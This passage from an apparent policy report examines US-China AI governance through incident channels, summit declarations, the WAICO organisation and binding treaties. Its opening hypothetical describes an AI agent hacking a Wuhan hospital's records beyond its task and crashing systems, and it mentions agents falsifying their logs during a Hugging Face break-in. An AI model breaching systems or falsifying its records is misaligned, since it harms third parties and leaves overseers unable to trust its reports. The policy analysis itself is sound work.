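### A worked example: an American agent in a Chinese hospital

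Suppose an American company asks an AI agent to collect data on a drug's side effects. The agent finds useful records behind a password at a hospital in Wuhan and exploits a software flaw to get in. It copies the records, and the hospital's booking system crashes.

The hospital would probably learn of the attack first, and its managers would have to report a serious one to the Chinese authorities within hours. Investigators might trace the traffic to rented servers in Singapore and recognise from its speed and pattern that an AI agent was responsible. They still would not know whether the agent had acted on its own, a criminal had misused an American model, or American spies were using the company as cover.

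The company might not know about the break-in. If its monitoring did catch the agent, the engineers would stop it and call their lawyers. California's law might not require a report. It covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The American government could therefore learn about the break-in from China.

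This is close to what happened in Australia, where the government learned of the OpenAI agent's break-in about three months late. But Australia, as an American ally, had no reason to suspect a US attack, while Chinese officials would have reason to from the start.

If He Lifeng's office called the Treasury that evening, the Treasury would have to ask the American cybersecurity agency to find out who rented the servers, then find someone at the company who could explain what the agent was doing. For several hours, the Americans could honestly say only that they did not know. A quick denial would be tempting but dangerous, because if it proved false, the Chinese would have less reason to believe the next one.

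Once the Americans had an explanation, the Chinese would have to decide whether to believe it. A simple probability calculation shows why a bare assurance is worth so little. Say Chinese officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that the break-in was an accident. The Americans would certainly call it an accident if it was one, but they would probably say so after a deliberate attack too, perhaps nine times in ten. Hearing the claim should raise the Chinese estimate only to

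0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 22 per cent

Now suppose the Americans also hand over a complete list of the machines that the agent entered, including some that the Chinese had not found. If they would do this in 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, the estimate rises to

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67 per cent

The percentages are invented, but the general principle is that information is persuasive if an attacker would be unwilling to give it. A call made before the Chinese had noticed anything would be very convincing, because spies rarely reveal a successful break-in. To call that early, the American government would need to hear from the company within hours.

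Some evidence would be weaker than it looked. The company could promise to shut the agent down at exactly 10 p.m., and Chinese investigators could watch the traffic stop. That would show that the Americans controlled the agent, but it wouldn't rule out spying. The agent's logs might be false, as they were when agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The server provider's records would be harder for the agent to alter. The investigators could compare them with the hospital's records, although they would still have to trust an American or Singaporean business.

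The software flaw would be the hardest thing to share. Chinese engineers would need to know about it to protect other hospitals, but American hospitals might use the same software, and Chinese spies could exploit the flaw there. The Americans could first tell the software's maker and advise the Wuhan hospital to disconnect certain machines, and give Beijing the full details once a fix was available.

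A working channel would not stop the agent, but it might lead Chinese officials to wait a day before retaliating, which could be enough time to establish what happened. The example also assumes there is an American company to call. If the agent ran on a downloaded open-weight model, both governments might be unable to tell whose it was.

### Which promises could anyone see broken?

The table places each commitment on the four degrees of joint governance.

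| Commitment | Who has stated it | Degree | What a visible breach would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI talks, 2023 | Both | Talks | None, since the presidents set no schedule |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Both | About a limit, but not binding | Almost none short of a launch |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Both | Talks | No exchange in November |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Both | Warnings | A serious incident becomes public and nobody had called |
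| Exchange of testing practices, 2026 | Bessent, as an expectation | A step towards shared standards | None |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Bessent | About a limit, but not binding | Almost none |
| "Joint guardrails", 2026 | Trump | Unclear | None until they have contents |

There is no public evidence that either government has broken any of these commitments. For most of them this means little, because a breach would not become public. Only the November exchange had a deadline. The promises that would limit what the two armed forces do are the hardest to check.

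The channel is the commitment the two governments could most easily make verifiable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before an emergency. The operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow kept such a habit by sending each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so that each side would know within the hour if the other had stopped answering.

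## What the rivalry has done to summits, the United Nations and new institutions

Other governments have no say in the US-China dialogue or the incident channel. They deal with the two powers at summits, at the UN and in new organisations. Since the Bletchley summit, the United States and China have accepted the same text only when it required very little of them, and each has built institutions that the other does not belong to.

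### What each power signed after Bletchley

The table covers the main multilateral events on AI from March 2024 to November 2026. "Consensus" means governments adopted a text without a vote.

| Event | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, March 2024: resolution on safe AI for development | Sponsored | Co-sponsored |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024: leaders' declaration | Signed | Not a signatory |
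| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024: ministers' statement | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| UN General Assembly, July 2024: resolution on building AI capacity | Co-sponsored | Sponsored |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| UN General Assembly, August 2025: terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
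| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly, February 2026: appointment of the panel | Voted against | Voted for |
| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Attended; nothing to sign | Attended; nothing to sign |
| UN weapons conference, Geneva, November 2026: decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

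### Does China sign while America refuses?

Xi sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit of February 2025 as his special envoy, and China was one of more than 60 countries to sign the declaration, according to Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025). Vance attended but did not sign. This fits the usual account that China signs international texts on AI and the United States refuses, but DW (2025) notes that Britain did not sign either. The British government said the text had too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice, which is almost the opposite of Vance's complaint about excessive regulation.

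In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed on the terms of a scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no country may have more than two. They summarise the evidence on civilian AI and may not prescribe policy. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, though it has two American members, as many as China has.

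The positions were reversed at the Seoul summit of May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three documents, all of which the United States signed and none of which China signed. The leaders' declaration promised to "protect and promote democratic values", which a one-party state would have found hard to sign. But that wording is not in the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed on the next day. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), even though Chinese and American officials had met in Geneva eight days before the meeting. The countries that did join extended beyond American allies and included India,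 Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

The ministers' statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers named two kinds of severe risk: models that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying themselves. They planned to work with companies on thresholds for such risks and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Sixteen companies made a similar promise in Seoul to define unacceptable risks, and the UK government noted that they included companies from China as well as the United States, Europe and the Middle East. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu, now called Z.AI, though the Chinese government itself made no commitments at the summit.

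Despite their rivalry, the United States and China backed each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024. China was among more than 120 co-sponsors of the American resolution in March, on safe AI for sustainable development, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors of the Chinese resolution in July, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The Chinese resolution called for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, a phrase that Chinese diplomats could use against American chip controls. The Biden administration risked little by supporting it, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

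Whether the United States accepted a text depended more on when it was issued than on a general dislike of signing. It accepted all five of the 2024 texts in the table, when Biden was president, but has rejected three of the six issued since Trump returned to office. China accepted only two of the five in 2024 but has accepted five of the six since. Chinese officials may have become keener on international texts, or they may have noticed that signing made a better impression once the United States had begun rejecting some.

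Whether the two governments agree also depends on the subject. Both accepted the two resolutions, the terms of the UN panel, the New Delhi declaration and the decision to draft weapons rules. None of these requires a developer to test a model or an army to give up a weapon.

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, according to the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". The endorsers mostly "take note" of projects such as a shared library of tools for testing AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Michael Kratsios could therefore reject global governance of AI at the summit without contradicting the declaration his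 government endorsed there.

### Armies and autonomous weapons

US and Chinese support has declined most clearly at the summits on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. Only the United States endorsed the "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that the document from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 was the first outcome document in the series that neither country endorsed.

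China's main objection to the blueprint it refused to endorse in Seoul was to language on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to the legal website Just Security. Yet two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use them. China may have accepted the Lima wording because it was narrower than the Western formula in the blueprint. It may also have preferred to make the promise to another nuclear power, as an equal, rather than sign a text that others had drafted.

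The A Coruña document placed no tougher legal demands on armies than its predecessors. It asked governments to affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI, keep clear chains of command, and share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. Delegates told Waldersee (2026), who covered the summit for Reuters, that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, a reason unrelated to China.

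On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

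The conference works by consensus, so either power could have blocked the decision. Neither did, which is somewhat encouraging, especially after A Coruña, but either can still block the finished text. The definition of an autonomous weapon will matter as much as the text's legal form, given how narrow China's definition was in 2022.

### The safety institutes and the American export programme

The American-led institutions began with testing. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to build a network of AI safety institutes that would share information about models' abilities and limits, monitor incidents, and develop tests together. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China's counterpart to these institutes,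 CnAISDA, appeared a few months later and is not a member.

The network extends the testing agreement from the second day at Bletchley to a slightly different group. Its members have run the same tests on the same models to find out whether their results agree, because one government cannot rely on another's tests unless they do. They cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model. The network continued after the change of president in Washington, but in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

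Since 2025 the American government has put more effort into exporting AI. In July of that year Trump ordered the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios added a "Tech Corps", which would send American volunteers abroad through the Peace Corps to help countries use AI.

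The network helps governments find out what any country's models can do, while the export programme helps American companies sell theirs. A country that buys the package gets better technology than China can offer, but Washington could cut off its access, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### WAICO: members, votes and money

China has combined its offer of technology and its ideas about rules in a single organisation, WAICO. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement to create it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

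SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the members by name. The 29 founders were:

- **Asia, including Russia:** China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Oman.
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia.
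- **Latin America:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.
- **Europe:** Belarus and Serbia.

Eight more countries signed within about two weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records Dominica's signature on 30 July and those of Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

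SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that 37 of these countries have nearly half the world's population. Based on national population figures, their share is closer to 40 per cent, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

By the end of July no member of the G7 or the European Union had signed, nor had Australia, South Korea, Singapore, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Nigeria or Mexico. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law, mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The membership lists only partly support this. Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran belong to both, but India, Egypt and the Emirates are in BRICS and had not signed.

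The agreement, which Magliveras (2026) reviews article by article, is modest. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, build skills, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and support the UN's work on AI. None of these functions allows it to inspect a laboratory or limit a model. Its two organs are a Council of all members, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out.

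The voting rules allow the other members to outvote China, which had favoured consensus in its 2023 Initiative. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, so with 38 members, 26 would be a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision. In practice, the other members are unlikely to outvote China, because it hosts the organisation and supplies most of the technology.

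WAICO's members pay annual contributions according to the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, which has ten classes and a special one for the least developed countries. Companies, individuals and other governments can also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes, and WAICO may earn revenue from its projects. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund a body that recommends technology to the company's customers, and the Council would have to decide whether that contribution distorted WAICO's purposes.

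The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify. Magliveras worries about what happens if few others ratify. With three members, two would be a quorum, and those two could take every decision for the organisation. A member can leave with a year's notice.

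WAICO's relation to the UN is ambiguous. China presents it as support for the UN, while China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls it a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO has no rules so far. Magliveras thinks that if it ever produced detailed ones, the UN could hardly ignore them, because the UN's own panel and Dialogue cannot make law and nobody there is discussing a treaty. Such rules would give China a way to influence UN discussions through an organisation it designed.

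### What other countries do

Many governments join whichever initiatives are open to them. Kenya belongs to the American-led testing network, signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, endorsed the military AI document in A Coruña and is a founding member of WAICO. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organizations. At least 19 of WAICO's first 37 signatories also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. WAICO members do not always take Beijing's position, as Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal endorsed the A Coruña document that China refused.

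Kazakhstan has benefited from working with both powers. It gets American hardware and has a seat in WAICO, the Chinese organisation, and neither power has made it choose between them. Its government built a national supercomputer with Nvidia H200 chips, and in November 2025 it announced a $2 billion agreement for more Nvidia technology while President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was visiting Washington. In July 2026 Tokayev went to Shanghai and said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI.

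Other countries have had to choose a supplier. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the announcement after it attracted attention in Washington. Malaysia still cooperated with China, joining WAICO a year later. Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus had less choice, because American sanctions and export controls already kept them from buying the best American chips.

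Joining WAICO does not protect a country from American rules. The chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, three of which, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, are founding members. The rule was aimed at data centres that serve Chinese companies, not at WAICO. Still, it shows why such governments want another source of technology and why they cannot risk losing access to American technology.

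Explaining China's appeal, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that the country "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that have fallen behind in AI, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The word "portrays" suggests that the diplomat did not entirely believe this, but a government can doubt China's motives and still want the training places.

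India has tried to lead a group of its own. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit, the first in the series held in a developing country, as a display of India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 91 countries and organisations had joined the summit's declaration by 24 February. But Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found that people who wanted a path for middle powers left with mixed feelings, because the week produced a lot of investment and few binding commitments.

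India also leaned towards the United States while presenting itself as independent, by joining Pax Silica, the American group on chips and minerals, during the summit. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group that includes China, Russia and India, has its own declaration on AI. The opening, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, names nine member states but not India.

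European governments have relied on law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, wrote the first AI treaty intended to be binding and opened it for signature in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers AI there. These are the most detailed AI rules that anyone outside the United States and China has written, and companies from both countries want to sell in the European market.

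### Has the rivalry emptied global governance, or made both powers offer more?

Some argue that the rivalry has stripped global AI governance of substance, and there is considerable evidence that the substance has gone. In 2023 both powers accepted a warning about catastrophic harm. In 2024 ministers planned thresholds for severe risks, but the Paris declaration that followed contained none. By 2026 both powers could endorse a summit declaration because it did not mention risk. The military summits lost the support of China and then of the United States. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, describes global AI governance as fragmented and politically charged, and says geopolitical, economic and moral disagreements all contribute.

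It is less clear that the rivalry is to blame. The French and Indian hosts wanted to talk about investment and development, and texts tend to get vaguer as more countries have to accept them. The United States changed its position after an election. At A Coruña, some delegations were worried about Washington's quarrel with Europe.

Institutions that only one power belongs to are a better test of whether the rivalry is the main obstacle to stricter rules, and they suggest that it is not. The two powers have rarely accepted stricter rules in each other's absence. The Seoul documents, which China did not sign, are more specific about dangerous models than anything both powers have accepted since, but they are not binding. WAICO, which the United States does not belong to, has no power to limit AI. China was absent from the drafting of the Council of Europe's treaty, yet American negotiators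 still wanted weaker obligations for private companies, and the final text lets each country decide how to deal with the private sector.

The rivalry could still affect these negotiations, because a government may refuse strict rules for fear that an absent rival will ignore them. The American argument about falling behind China follows this reasoning. The test therefore doesn't rule out the rivalry as a cause of weak rules, but it does show that bringing both powers into the same negotiations would not be enough to secure strict ones.

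But competition has also led both powers to offer other countries more help with technology. China offers open-weight models, 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system, and the United States offers subsidised packages and volunteers. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, Chinese officials presented their low-cost open models as a public good that could reduce inequality in AI, while American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW. Developing countries would probably get less from each power without this competition.

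Competition has not produced better rules, because a government that wants customers has little reason to propose restrictions. The offers it has produced serve the governments making them. Schaefer thinks Xi is betting that WAICO, based in Shanghai, will attract countries that are priced out of the best American models and wary of institutions they did not build. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to countries adopting Chinese standards by default. The American export packages could likewise lead countries to adopt American standards by default.

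Both claims are therefore partly right. Poorer countries have more tools to choose from than they had in 2023, but they are no better protected from an accident with a frontier model in California or Hangzhou. Most of the institutions they have joined were not designed to provide that protection.

### Which rules now bind the two powers

No treaty specifically on AI binds the United States or China. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it, and Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that no country had ratified it. China has not signed it. Once WAICO's agreement takes effect, it will oblige China to pay its contributions and host the organisation, but not to restrict Chinese developers.

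Older treaties apply whatever technology a government uses. Both countries have ratified the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons, so neither may use an AI model to design such a weapon. Both are bound by the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians and prisoners from an AI-guided attack as much as from any other. China, unlike the United States, has joined a 1977 protocol that requires governments to review whether new weapons are lawful, though the American military conducts such reviews under its own policy. None of these treaties limits how capable a model may become, and the biological weapons convention has no inspectors.

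The strictest foreign rules apply to companies. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic" risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The largest Chinese training runs have used about twice that much compute, and the leading American ones have used more. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. An American or Chinese company can avoid these duties by keeping a model out of the European market, and the Act does not cover military AI.
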